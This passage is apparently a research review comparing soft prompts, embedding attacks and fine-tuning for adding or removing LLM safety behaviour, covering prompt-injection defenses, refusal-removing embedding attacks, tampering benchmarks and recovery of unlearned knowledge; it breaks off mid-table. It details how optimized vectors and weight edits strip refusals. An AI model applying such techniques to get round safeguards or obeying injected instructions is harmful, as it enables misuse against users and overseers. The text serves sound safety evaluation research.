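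Two of the eight models, Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama Instruct, had been through extensive safety training, which allows a rough comparison with the other six. With no prompt, these two complied with an average of 2% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and 1% of the AdvBench requests, while the other six complied with 62% and 66%. With DRO, those six complied with 1.8% of the requests in each set. On direct requests, a soft prompt therefore brought models with little safety training to about the level of models with a lot of it. However, the six were chat models whose fine-tuning may have included some refusals, so the soft prompt did not necessarily create the behavior from nothing.

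The training objective matters a great deal. When requests included adversarial suffixes, Llama 2 Chat complied with 2% of them with no prompt, 27% with the ordinary soft prompt, which was supposed to make it safer, and none with DRO. The ordinary soft prompt was trained to make certain responses likely on 200 simple questions, and this apparently interfered with the model's existing refusals.

The trained vectors stayed close to the words they started from. When Zheng and colleagues looked up the nearest real token to each vector, 18 of their 24 trained DRO prompts matched the original text exactly. Reading the nearest words therefore reveals almost nothing about how well a soft prompt works. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) also started from a handwritten safety prompt and improved on it with a small amount of training data.

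### The same defense learned in vectors and in weights

The most direct comparison between a soft prompt and fine-tuning concerns a related behavior, resistance to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone has hidden an instruction in a web page or document that the model reads. The model should treat that instruction as part of the text and not obey it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained this behavior into four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They compared a five-vector soft prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same data and objective for each. Half of the 51,000 training examples contained an injected instruction, and the target was always the answer the model itself had given without the injection.

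The averages below come from the published scores for the four models. All rows except the last give attack success rates in percent. The last row gives the percentage of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Test | No defense | Five vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, handwritten attacks | 74.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| SEP | 79.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
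| TaskTracker | 27.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| InjecAgent, with software tools | 26.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, optimized suffixes | 95.2 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 28.8 |
| Ordinary requests | 29.8 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 28.1 |

Against handwritten attacks, a learned prompt of about 20,000 numbers did nearly as well as full fine-tuning, and the answers to ordinary requests were no worse. The differences were larger when the model used software tools or when the attacker optimized a suffix. These results are averages, and individual models varied widely. On Llama 3 8B, optimized suffixes succeeded 37.5% of the time against the learned prompt and 2.9% against full fine-tuning. On Falcon3 7B, they succeeded 59.4% of the time against the learned prompt and 73.1% against LoRA.

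The number of vectors needed also varied by model. One was enough for both Llama models, but Falcon3 with one vector still followed 70% of the handwritten injections. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. With one vector on Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the rate to a tenth of the chosen value raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 71.6%, no better than having no defense.

Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues got their best results by starting from random vectors. The trained vectors were over a hundred times larger than the model's word embeddings, and no ordinary text could have produced similar ones. Their position also mattered. Placing five vectors after the text stopped every handwritten attack, but it also lowered the win rate on ordinary requests from 29.1% to 5.1%.

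One result suggests a limit to what a learned prompt can do. Chen and colleagues tried a harder objective, SecAlign, which also trains the model to avoid the answer that the injection asks for. LoRA learned it with little loss of quality, reaching a win rate of 27.5%. The win rate was only 18.7% with one learned vector and 19.6% with twenty. But it was 26.8% with five, so the optimizer was probably at least part of the problem.

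### Adjusting the request itself

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, make small changes to the embeddings of the request, without adding any vectors, until the answer becomes harmless. At each step, their method tries several random changes, has the model write an answer for each, and scores the answers with OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text for 13 kinds of harm. The method then moves the embeddings in the direction that lowered the score. The changes are so small that each embedding stays closest to its original token.

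They tested it on 2,000 harmful requests disguised as role-play or in other ways. The moderation service had flagged 218 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 165 from Qwen3 14B and 17 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. After one or two steps on average, it flagged none from these three models. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the five models, the number fell only from 278 to 59.

The zeros are weak evidence because the method optimized the score from the same moderation service that judged the result, and stopped only when that score was low enough or it ran out of steps. Each request also got its own adjustment, so the experiment doesn't show that one input can change the model's behavior in general. But a very small change to a request's embedding was often enough to produce a safer answer. Saglam and Kalogerias think existing safety training is the reason, and suggest that Gemma did badly because it had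 less of this training or because its embeddings are smaller. They say their method amplifies safety training but can't fully replace it.

### Coverage, resistance and deletion

There is good evidence that learned prompts can recreate safety training on direct, single-turn requests, but longer interactions are mostly untested. A prefix's share of the attention shrinks as a conversation grows, and URIAL's poor performance on second turns is another reason for caution, although it does not involve refusal. Ordinary safety training has a similar weakness, since it acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response and has less effect once a harmful answer has begun. Further training can in principle correct this in the weights, but nobody has shown that a soft prompt can stop a model from continuing a harmful answer it has already started.

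Resistance to attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Zheng and colleagues tested DRO against suffixes optimized on Llama 2 Chat without the safety prompt, and DRO held compliance to 3.1%. Chen and colleagues let the attacker optimize against the defensive vectors themselves, and the attack succeeded nearly half the time. The two experiments test different behaviors, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but DRO would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about it. Both experiments used suffixes made of real tokens. Neither tested an attacker who can supply free vectors and therefore has many more options.

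The largest difference from safety training is that anyone who controls the whole input can leave the prompt out. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several chat models to remove the refusal direction, then tested them on 159 harmful requests with and without the developer's standard system prompt. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without the prompt and 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Llama 2 could therefore still refuse when a written prompt told it to, even after losing its main refusal direction, which supports the later finding that refusal has more than one route. The prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 74.8% of the requests without it and 79.2% with it. Qwen's prompt contains no explicit safety rules, but further tests suggested that the wording did not fully explain the result.

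Arditi and colleagues point out that someone running the model would drop the system prompt. A company that serves a model through an API can add its safety prompt to every request and prevent users from removing it, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't. Chen and colleagues present easy removal as an advantage, since developers can leave out the defensive vectors when they trust everything the model will read.

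Safety training can also be undone. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model with their method costs less than $5 in computing. This requires access to the weights and some technical skill, whereas deleting a prompt requires no money or skill.

### Does safety training only mask unwanted skills?

If a short input can switch refusal on, safety training may add refusal to a model while leaving its harmful skills intact. Petrov and colleagues argue for this using prompts that switch refusal off. Their theory and toy experiments suggest that a prompt can bring out or combine skills a model already has but can't give it new ones. Since adversarial prompts get harmful answers from safety-trained models, the skills behind those answers must still be in the weights, and the training must have masked them.

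The argument assumes that no prompt can add a skill, which Petrov and colleagues did not prove for large models. They also base their conclusion on attacks by Zou and colleagues (2023), which append a suffix to the request, but their theory does not cover soft prompts or text placed after the user's words. This assumption may have exceptions even for prefixes, since the prefixes in *Cartridges* helped a model translate a language it presumably knew very little about.

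Counting bits supports the same conclusion without that premise. A 20-token suffix carries at most about 300 bits, wherever it appears in the input. If the model responds with pages of specific, correct detail, nearly all of it must come from the weights. This argument is less decisive for soft prompts, because a single vector can supply Llama 3.1 8B with more than 4,500 bits. But vectors contain only what their training put there. The translation prefix was trained on a textbook about the language. If an attacker instead optimizes vectors only to make the model start its answer cooperatively, the technical content that follows must come from the model.

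Safety training might remove a harmful skill but leave its harmless parts, such as knowledge of chemistry and the ability to write instructions. A prompt could then lead the model to recombine these parts, as a prefix combined sorting and adding in Petrov and colleagues' 40-layer model. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from a successful attack whether training had masked the skill or taken it apart. If they count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, some of those answers may be vague or wrong, and these show only that the model stopped refusing.

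Arditi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for masking than successful prompts are. Their edit used harmful requests but no harmful answers, and it only removed a direction, so it can't have taught the models anything about how to carry out the requests. The edited models still gave harmful answers. They also kept their general abilities, with MMLU exam scores changing by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family. This makes it hard to believe that safety training had removed the underlying knowledge from the models tested. However, refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so the result leaves open whether unlearning, which is designed to, succeeds.

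## Removing refusal with learned embeddings

Arditi and colleagues removed refusal by editing a model's activations or weights. An embedding attack tries to do the same through the input alone. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, kept a model's weights fixed, placed between 1 and 20 free vectors after the user's request, and adjusted those vectors by gradient descent so that the model would begin its response by agreeing to help. With x for the request, s for the vectors and y for the agreeing opening, the attack minimizes

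−log p(y | x, s; θ₁)

where θ₁ is the safety-trained model's weights. The opening usually restates the request and announces that an answer follows. It contains nothing of the answer itself.

The loss is computed only on this opening, so the attack depends on the model continuing as it began. This is likely because ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the size of the vectors because they wanted to find the worst the model could do. They didn't change the request's embeddings, since that risked overfitting and worse text. Petrov and colleagues' limits on prefixes don't apply because the vectors come after the request.

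### One request or many

In an individual attack, the optimizer finds new vectors for each request. In a universal attack, it finds a single s that minimizes the average loss over N requests:

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s; θ₁)

An individual attack is useful for finding out what information a model contains, but its vectors may work for only one request. To show that safety training has been undone, a universal attack must work on requests that were not used to optimize it.

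Schwinn and colleagues trained universal attacks on either 130 or 260 of 520 harmful requests and tested them on the rest. The table gives success rates in percent for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. "Final" is the success rate with the vectors from the end of training. "Any of 20" counts a request as a success if at least one of 20 sets of vectors saved during training got an answer.

| Learned vectors | 130 training requests, final | 130 training requests, any of 20 | 260 training requests, final | 260 training requests, any of 20 |
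|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 | 98.5 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 89.0 | 100 | 67.3 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 66.9 | 99.0 | 79.6 | 98.8 |

A single learned vector of 4,096 numbers stopped the model from refusing about nine in ten requests that were not used in training. This is strong evidence that the input changed the model's rule for when to refuse. Using more vectors did not help, and vectors from the end of training consistently did worse than earlier ones, so the attack seems to overfit to its training requests if it runs too long.

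But the held-out requests were fairly similar to the training requests. Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that their attacks failed to get another model to answer. Eleven are about illegal drugs, and two of those differ only in the last couple of words. With so much repetition in the collection, many held-out requests probably closely resembled a training request.

In this first set of experiments, the evidence that learned embeddings can undo safety training comes mainly from Llama 2. Mistral 7B v0.1 had not been trained to refuse, and Llama Guard is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Vicuna is a chat model, but an earlier attack with text suffixes had already succeeded on 99% of requests to it, compared with 56% for Llama 2.

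### The comparison with fine-tuning

Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with an embedding attack as ways to remove refusal from Llama 2 7B. They trained universal vectors on 130 requests and tested both methods on the remaining 390. Fine-tuning had an 88.8% success rate after 50 steps. The embedding attack matched this after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using about a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did. It also needed no examples of harmful answers, only requests and agreeing openings.

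The fine-tuning baseline was a single run with a memory-saving version of LoRA. It was trained on 100 conversations from an Anthropic collection in which people had tried to get harmful answers out of an AI system, whereas the vectors were trained on requests from the collection that also supplied the test requests. Schwinn and colleagues do not report searching for better fine-tuning settings, and a few more steps or more suitable data might well have closed the five-point gap.

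Steps are also a poor unit of comparison. If each attack step averages over all 130 requests, as the formula implies, 30 steps process 3,900 requests, while 50 fine-tuning steps with ten examples each process 500. The memory saving is more convincing, because an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged doesn't have to store the quantities needed to update them.

For the version published at a conference later in 2024, Schwinn and colleagues switched to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, training on one half and testing on the other. They also replaced their measure of success with a judge model. The attack now matched fine-tuning after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20. The fine-tuning figure is still exactly 88.8%, even though both the requests and the measure changed, so they may have carried over the old result.

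The experiment supports the claim that one short input can remove refusal about as often as a brief fine-tuning run. I would not put much weight on the stronger claim that vectors beat fine-tuning.

### What the keyword measure counted

In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "Sorry". They acknowledge that this test can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal because it includes one of the phrases, or count nonsense as a success because it includes none.

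The 12 failures on Mistral look like errors of the first kind. All 12 requests contain the string "legal", 11 in "illegal" and one in "legally". Twelve failures out of 520 also gives a success rate of 97.7%, the same as Mistral's score in most of the universal attacks. Most likely, the model agreed to help and repeated the wording of the request, which matched an entry on the list.

Two of the sample outputs suggest the opposite error too, since both would pass as successes despite their flaws. One is a guide to committing fraud, given in response to a request about getting away with killing a neighbor. The other is an extortion email in which the kidnappers have "killed one of their fingers".

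It is also unclear how much of the opening the model wrote. The preprint's appendix describes generating 100 tokens after the request, the vectors and the target opening. If the opening was supplied during the test, some of the effect comes from the opening rather than the vectors, because a model is less likely to refuse when its answer already begins with agreement. Supplying the same opening without the vectors would separate the two effects.

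### A benchmark in which changing the weights worked better

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text to see whether safety training erodes by accident, and one is an embedding attack. They scored responses with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 for a refusal and otherwise a score based on how specific and convincing the response is.

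The averages over models for the six harmful fine-tuning attacks were:

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning means fine-tuning on harmful examples that all share an added framing, like those people use in prompts to get around refusals. The version with competing objectives was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. No model resisted every attack. Each model's worst score was above 0.74, and for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no extra defenses it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

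The embedding attack increased harmfulness much less than the fine-tuning attacks did. Hossain and colleagues call the increase "comparatively mild" for models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and their discussion gives averages only for the fine-tuning attacks. They also found that the embedding attack cost about seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning attack.

The difference in compute is less of a contradiction than it seems. Their embedding attack follows *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), which optimized separate vectors for each request. The attacker must repeat that optimization for every new request, whereas a fine-tuned model can answer any number of them after one training run. Attacking a single request takes very little compute. Schwinn and colleagues report an average of between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the model. A universal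 attack also needs only one training run, so the sevenfold figure is not evidence of how much compute universal vectors require.

The mild effect is harder to explain, because an individual attack is supposed to be the easy case. Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% success with individual attacks on every model in the published version of their paper.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The published 100% success rate is partly due to the number of tries. It counts a request as a success if any of 20 responses, spread over the course of the optimization, was harmful. If each response had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, about 99% of requests would succeed within 20 tries. In practice the chances are not independent, but the effect is large. In the preprint, individual attacks with 20 vectors on Llama 2 succeeded 68.5% of the time when Schwinn and colleagues counted only the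 first response to begin with the target opening, and 100% of the time when any try could count. Schwinn and Geisler found the same effect in a model trained to resist such attacks, where allowing 20 responses raised success from 51.7% to 100%.

More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mislabeled 2% of safe responses as harmful, about a third of requests that got only safe responses would count as broken after 20 tries. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, though other responses to the same request were harmful. They also found three harmful responses among 20 that the judge had labeled safe. Given both checks, the judge probably wasn't inflating their results much, and an attacker who can run a model at home can try 20 times and keep the best answer. But a success rate over 20 tries is a different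 measure from an average score for responses.

Attack success rate and StrongREJECT also measure different things. If a model answers 90% of requests, but its answers are vague and average 0.4, the attack success rate is 90% and the mean StrongREJECT score is 0.36. Fine-tuning on complete harmful answers teaches a model what a full answer looks like. The embedding attack trains only on the first line, so its score would probably drop more than fine-tuning's under a measure that rewards specific detail.

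Differences between the models probably matter less. Schwinn and colleagues ran their main fine-tuning comparison on Llama 2, while Hossain and colleagues used newer models, but the published version of the Schwinn paper includes a 100% success rate on Llama 3 70B. However, the models differed a lot in how much they refused before any attack. Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT, so it had little refusal to remove.

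Hossain and colleagues also limited how much ability an attack could destroy, accepting only settings that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, by at most 10% of its original value. When they chose settings for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 59% to 18%. Schwinn and colleagues set no such limit for their fine-tuned model. But the limit can't explain why weight attacks came out ahead in the benchmark, because it can only have lowered their harmfulness scores.

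That leaves tuning, which I suspect is the largest factor along with the number of tries. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, and reported the best one that met the limit. They chose it by the same StrongREJECT score they reported, which inflates that score slightly. The embedding attack used one setting for all 21 models, because a search would have taken too much compute.

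Embedding attacks are sensitive to such choices. Schwinn and Geisler raised the success rate on the same hardened model from the 9.6% found in an earlier evaluation to 51.7% just by changing how they optimized the vectors and where they started, before allowing any extra tries. Hossain and colleagues used this improved version, but a setting that suits two hardened models may not suit Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights.

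Schwinn and colleagues' comparison had the opposite imbalance, because they tried several optimization methods for the embedding attack and compared the best with a single fine-tuning run. In both studies, the method that was tuned more performed better. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that testing particular inputs gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior. A mild effect from an untuned attack is likewise only a lower bound.

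Neither study made a fair comparison between universal vectors and a LoRA update. A fair comparison would train both on the same requests, give both the same tuning budget, and use StrongREJECT to score one response to each held-out request.

### From an agreeing first line to a competent answer

Besides checking for refusal phrases, Schwinn and colleagues measured the responses' perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well, and scored their toxicity with a classifier. Responses had lower perplexity with the attack than without it. Toxicity rose significantly for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna, and attacked Llama 2 produced more toxic text than fine-tuned Llama 2 did.

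Neither measure shows whether an answer is useful. Low perplexity rules out gibberish, but repetitive text also scores low because it is predictable. The toxicity classifier detects explicit language but often missed subtler cases, and clear technical instructions need not contain any explicit language. The preprint's tests also cut answers off after 100 tokens, about a paragraph. Schwinn and colleagues say they did not check whether the answers were correct or whether the attack made the model hallucinate more.

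They also report that vectors with lower loss were associated with more toxic responses, which would mean that getting the model to open with agreement more reliably also makes its answer more harmful. But their graph shows the number of toxic responses at each loss level, not the share of responses that were toxic, so it partly reflects how often the attack reached each level. The final vectors also did worse than earlier ones on held-out requests, so lowering the loss further evidently stops helping at some point.

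*Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation (2025)* describes how such attacks fail on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Some responses collapse into repetition, and others drift from the user's request, because nothing in the attack preserves it. The paper proposes a rival method that has both problems less often, so it is not a neutral source on these failures. Still, they are what one would expect from a loss that covers only the first line of the response.

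Little is known about how well a model can reason with attack vectors in its input. Removing the vectors restores the original model exactly, which is an advantage over fine-tuning, but an attacker needs the model to be capable while they are present. Tarasov and colleagues found that a vector trained to store a text badly damaged a model's performance on exam questions. Removing refusal is a much simpler task than storing a text, so attack vectors might do much less damage. Schwinn and colleagues did not test general ability under attack. Hossain and colleagues analyzed how ability and harmfulness change together under eight attacks on six models, but apparently left out the embedding attack. Putting a universal set of vectors after ordinary exam questions would be an easy way to measure their effect on ability.

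The benchmark does show why ability matters for harm. After fine-tuning attacks, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models scored somewhat higher on StrongREJECT than the original models did, especially at 1 billion weights. They refused about as often but gave better answers. The original models often continued a request instead of answering it, and the smallest one did so in nine out of ten responses that Hossain and colleagues read. The most harmful model is therefore one that has lost its refusals but kept everything else that fine-tuning taught it about being helpful. An attack that leaves the weights unchanged is in principle well suited to producing such a model.

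### Larger models and models that reason first

The evidence on larger models is thin. Schwinn and colleagues' result on Llama 3 70B is for individual attacks, so it doesn't show that one set of vectors can remove refusal from a model of that size. Hossain and colleagues tested larger models only with fine-tuning attacks. After harmful LoRA training, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. The larger models were therefore no more resistant to changes to their weights. The same may be true of learned vectors, but that needs to be tested separately.

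Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are harder to attack this way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse? (2025)* studied four open models and found that the decision to refuse can form anywhere along the chain of thought. Holding the reasoning text fixed made refusals much more predictable, so the decision had not already been made when the reasoning began. Erasing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, still made the models answer harmful requests more often, but it worked less reliably than on ordinary chat models and made the reasoning models somewhat less capable.

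An attack that makes such a model begin by agreeing could still fail, because the model can refuse later in its response. But the same study found that for some requests, two opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite decisions, so a small change to the opening might be enough.

Learned vectors can have lasting effects on reasoning models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained one embedding to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each step of reasoning. Four reasoning models then kept generating text until they reached their maximum length on all three sets of mathematics problems tested. This attack wastes computing power and is unrelated to refusal, but it shows that a single vector's influence can last beyond the first few tokens. Unlike the refusal attack, which targets something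 that happens once, its loss targeted words that recur throughout the reasoning.

Newer models remain vulnerable to simpler methods that require no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested Qwen3.5 9B and two small models with special safeguards. Combining a malicious system prompt with a supplied opening for the response substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, as did erasing the refusal direction. Neither method uses learned embeddings, so the results don't show how well an embedding attack would work on these models. But an attacker who can use these simpler methods has little reason to optimize embeddings unless they work better.

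## Recovering knowledge that training was meant to remove

Removing a model's refusals only helps an attacker if the model has the information the attacker wants, so developers can try to remove it. They can use unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a particular body of knowledge, or leave the relevant documents out of the training data.

### What an embedding attack should find

If a model knows an answer but refuses to give it, an attack that only makes the model begin its reply cooperatively should be enough to get the answer. A single set of vectors should also work on many questions, including ones the attacker never used in training.

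A model that never learned the answer should make something up under the same attack. Vectors trained on some questions should not help it answer others, unless they make it a better guesser. But someone who already has the answer can train a vector that makes the model write that answer, because one vector can store hundreds of random words.

Unlearning usually consists of a short period of fine-tuning, which might erase the knowledge or might only stop the model from using it when someone asks. Schwinn and colleagues proposed embedding attacks as a way to find out which has happened, reasoning that a model can't output knowledge it no longer contains.

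### Harry Potter questions and invented authors

Schwinn and colleagues first tested a version of Llama 2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword. As in the attacks on refusal, they trained the vectors to produce an agreeing opening, and they checked that no opening gave away its answer. They also tried turning the internal vectors at every layer into text, in case an answer appeared in an earlier layer and later layers suppressed it.

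| Model and method | Questions answered, % |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, no attack | 34.5 |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.6 |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8 |
| One universal vector, text from the last layer | 25.5 |
| One universal vector, text from all layers | 30.9 |
| One universal vector, all layers, held-out questions | 28.6 |
| Embedding attack combined with random sampling | 38.2 |

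The held-out result is about 12 correct answers out of 42, after training on a quarter of the questions and testing on the rest. One universal vector did better than either 20 universal vectors or separate vectors for each question. This counts against the vectors having contained the answers, since using more vectors or training them on individual questions should then have helped.

All the attack results use a cumulative measure, as in the refusal tests, but here one correct response out of 100 counts as a success. When the method also reads text from all 32 layers, each question has up to 3,200 chances to be answered correctly. Some of the successes look like guessing. When asked to name the three-headed dog in the first book, the model under attack gave a string of emojis as names for dogs in several of the books before answering "Fluffy".

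Schwinn and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a model should not reveal deleted information even after many attempts. That makes sense for a password, because an attacker can try each candidate until one works, but less sense for a fact the attacker can't check. For example, someone who doesn't know the dog's name can't tell which of 3,200 texts contains the correct one.

The rates for single attempts are much lower. Random sampling gave a correct answer 3.6% of the time, and the embedding attack did so 9.7% of the time, counting only attempts that produced the agreeing opening. If each of the 100 random samples per question had an independent 3.6% chance of being correct, 97% of the questions would have been answered correctly at least once. Only 27.8% were, so the correct answers were concentrated on certain questions, which the model got right in about 13% of samples.

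The combined attack's 38.2% is higher than the original model's score, so the two scores aren't comparable. The original model had one attempt per question, and Schwinn and colleagues do not report how it would do with 100. The gap between 30.9% and 34.5% therefore makes the recovery look more complete than it was. The sampling result is still good evidence that this model had kept some of its knowledge, because sampling uses no learned input that could have supplied the answers. Schwinn and colleagues did choose the sampling temperature that worked best, but that is a single number used for all the questions.

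The second test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors whom no model could have known about before the dataset came out. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on it, then made the model unlearn 1% of the material with each of two methods. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack and between 0.49 and 0.54 with one. On held-out questions, the attacked models scored between 0.46 and 0.52.

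These scores are also cumulative. The paper describes them as the minimum over all responses, but presumably means the maximum. They are hard to interpret without the scores, under the same attack, of the model before unlearning and of a Llama 2 model that never saw TOFU. A response that restates the question in a full sentence shares many words with the reference answer, so even the model that never saw TOFU might score well above zero.

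### When the vector contains the answer

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on a model that had never been trained on the TOFU answers. They placed free vectors after each TOFU question and trained the vectors until the model wrote the exact answer, doubling their number, up to 16, whenever training failed. If unlearning had removed an answer, the attack should have needed more vectors on the unlearned model than on one that still knew the answer.

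A model that had never seen the invented authors needed about as many vectors to produce an answer as one fine-tuned on them. For Llama 2, the averages were 3.07 vectors without fine-tuning, 2.95 with it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven unlearning methods. Llama 3 8B gave nearly the same figures, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Chen and colleagues allowed more training steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

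Because the count rises by doubling, it could miss a small advantage for models that had kept the answers. Chen and colleagues also examined the vectors themselves, training a classifier to recognize which ones came from a model that had seen TOFU. The classifier fitted its training examples, but its results on the unlearned models were inconclusive.

They then used strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One vector made Llama write 150 random characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 contains about 980 bits, all of which must have come from the vector. An auditor who used this attack would therefore seem to find a text in a model whether or not the model had ever seen it.

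This rules out any audit that trains vectors on the answer. Schwinn and colleagues trained theirs only on an opening, so the optimizer never had the answers, and the objection does not apply in the same form. Their cumulative measure does leak some information about the answer, because the evaluator knows it and keeps any response that matches. Picking one text out of 3,200 adds at most 11.6 bits. That might be enough to find a common first name by luck, but probably not an unusual name like "Aragog" (Hagrid's giant spider), which the model also produced.

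Feng, Xu and colleagues extend the objection to prompts made of ordinary text in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, a learned prefix of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,300 four-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Feng and colleagues calculate that specifying correct answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the prefix could in principle have encoded the answers itself.

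By this count, the prefix could have stored the answers, but Łucki and colleagues trained it on fewer than ten questions, so the optimizer had no access to the other answers.

Feng and colleagues also tried to inject knowledge deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the test until it overfitted, trained a text prefix on that model using seven of the questions, and gave the prefix to the original model. Its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, but a prefix trained on seven questions seems unlikely to transfer the answers to hundreds of others. It may instead have made a small model better at multiple-choice tests. Either way, the prefix raised the score by 14 points in a model that had unlearned nothing, so the same rise in an unlearned model would be poor evidence of recovered knowledge.

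### Telling retrieval from injection

Testing on held-out questions is the most useful control. If the optimizer never had the answer to a question, a correct response must come from the model's own knowledge or from guessing. Limiting the size of the prompt is a weaker control when the prompt consists of free vectors, because a single vector can supply Llama 3.1 8B with more than 4,500 bits, and a full answer key for WMDP-Bio takes only 2,600.

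Held-out questions are not enough to show that a model has recovered knowledge if the test has patterns the model can learn. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on held-out questions, although it could not have known the answers. WMDP-Bio has a similar weakness. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

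An auditor therefore also needs a model that never saw the material. If A is accuracy on held-out questions, the quantity of interest is

A(unlearned model with s) − A(never-trained model with s′)

where s and s′ are prompts trained in the same way, on the same questions, for each model. If an attack raises both models to 45%, it has found no sign of retained knowledge. TOFU makes this comparison cheap, because any model older than the dataset will do. For knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, someone has to train a second model from scratch.

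A third approach uses an intervention that carries too little information to supply the answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tried rewording the WMDP-Bio questions and adding irrelevant text. Adding Hindi filler text raised one unlearned model's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The filler was unrelated to the answers, and choosing the best of several rewordings adds only a few bits of information.

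Fine-tuning the weights can also restore accuracy without supplying the answers. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on five examples from outside the unlearned material raised accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% the model scored before unlearning. Five unrelated examples can't have taught it hundreds of facts, although they may have restored its ability to answer in the expected form. Both results are better evidence of retained knowledge than any result from a vector trained on the answer.

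### Inputs and weight changes on the same unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues compared embedding attacks with ten other attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Five of the eleven attacks used text, and the other six changed the model's embeddings, internal vectors or weights. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one model published by another group gave them 65 models.

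Che and colleagues made every attack universal so that success could not come from forcing particular answers. Their embedding attack altered the embeddings of the standard line that introduces the test, with a limit on how far the vectors could move. They trained it on 64 questions excluded from the evaluation.

The table shows the version of each model that best combined low accuracy on WMDP-Bio with good general ability. Accuracies are in percent, and MT-Bench scores measure the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

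| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best attack on vectors or weights | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
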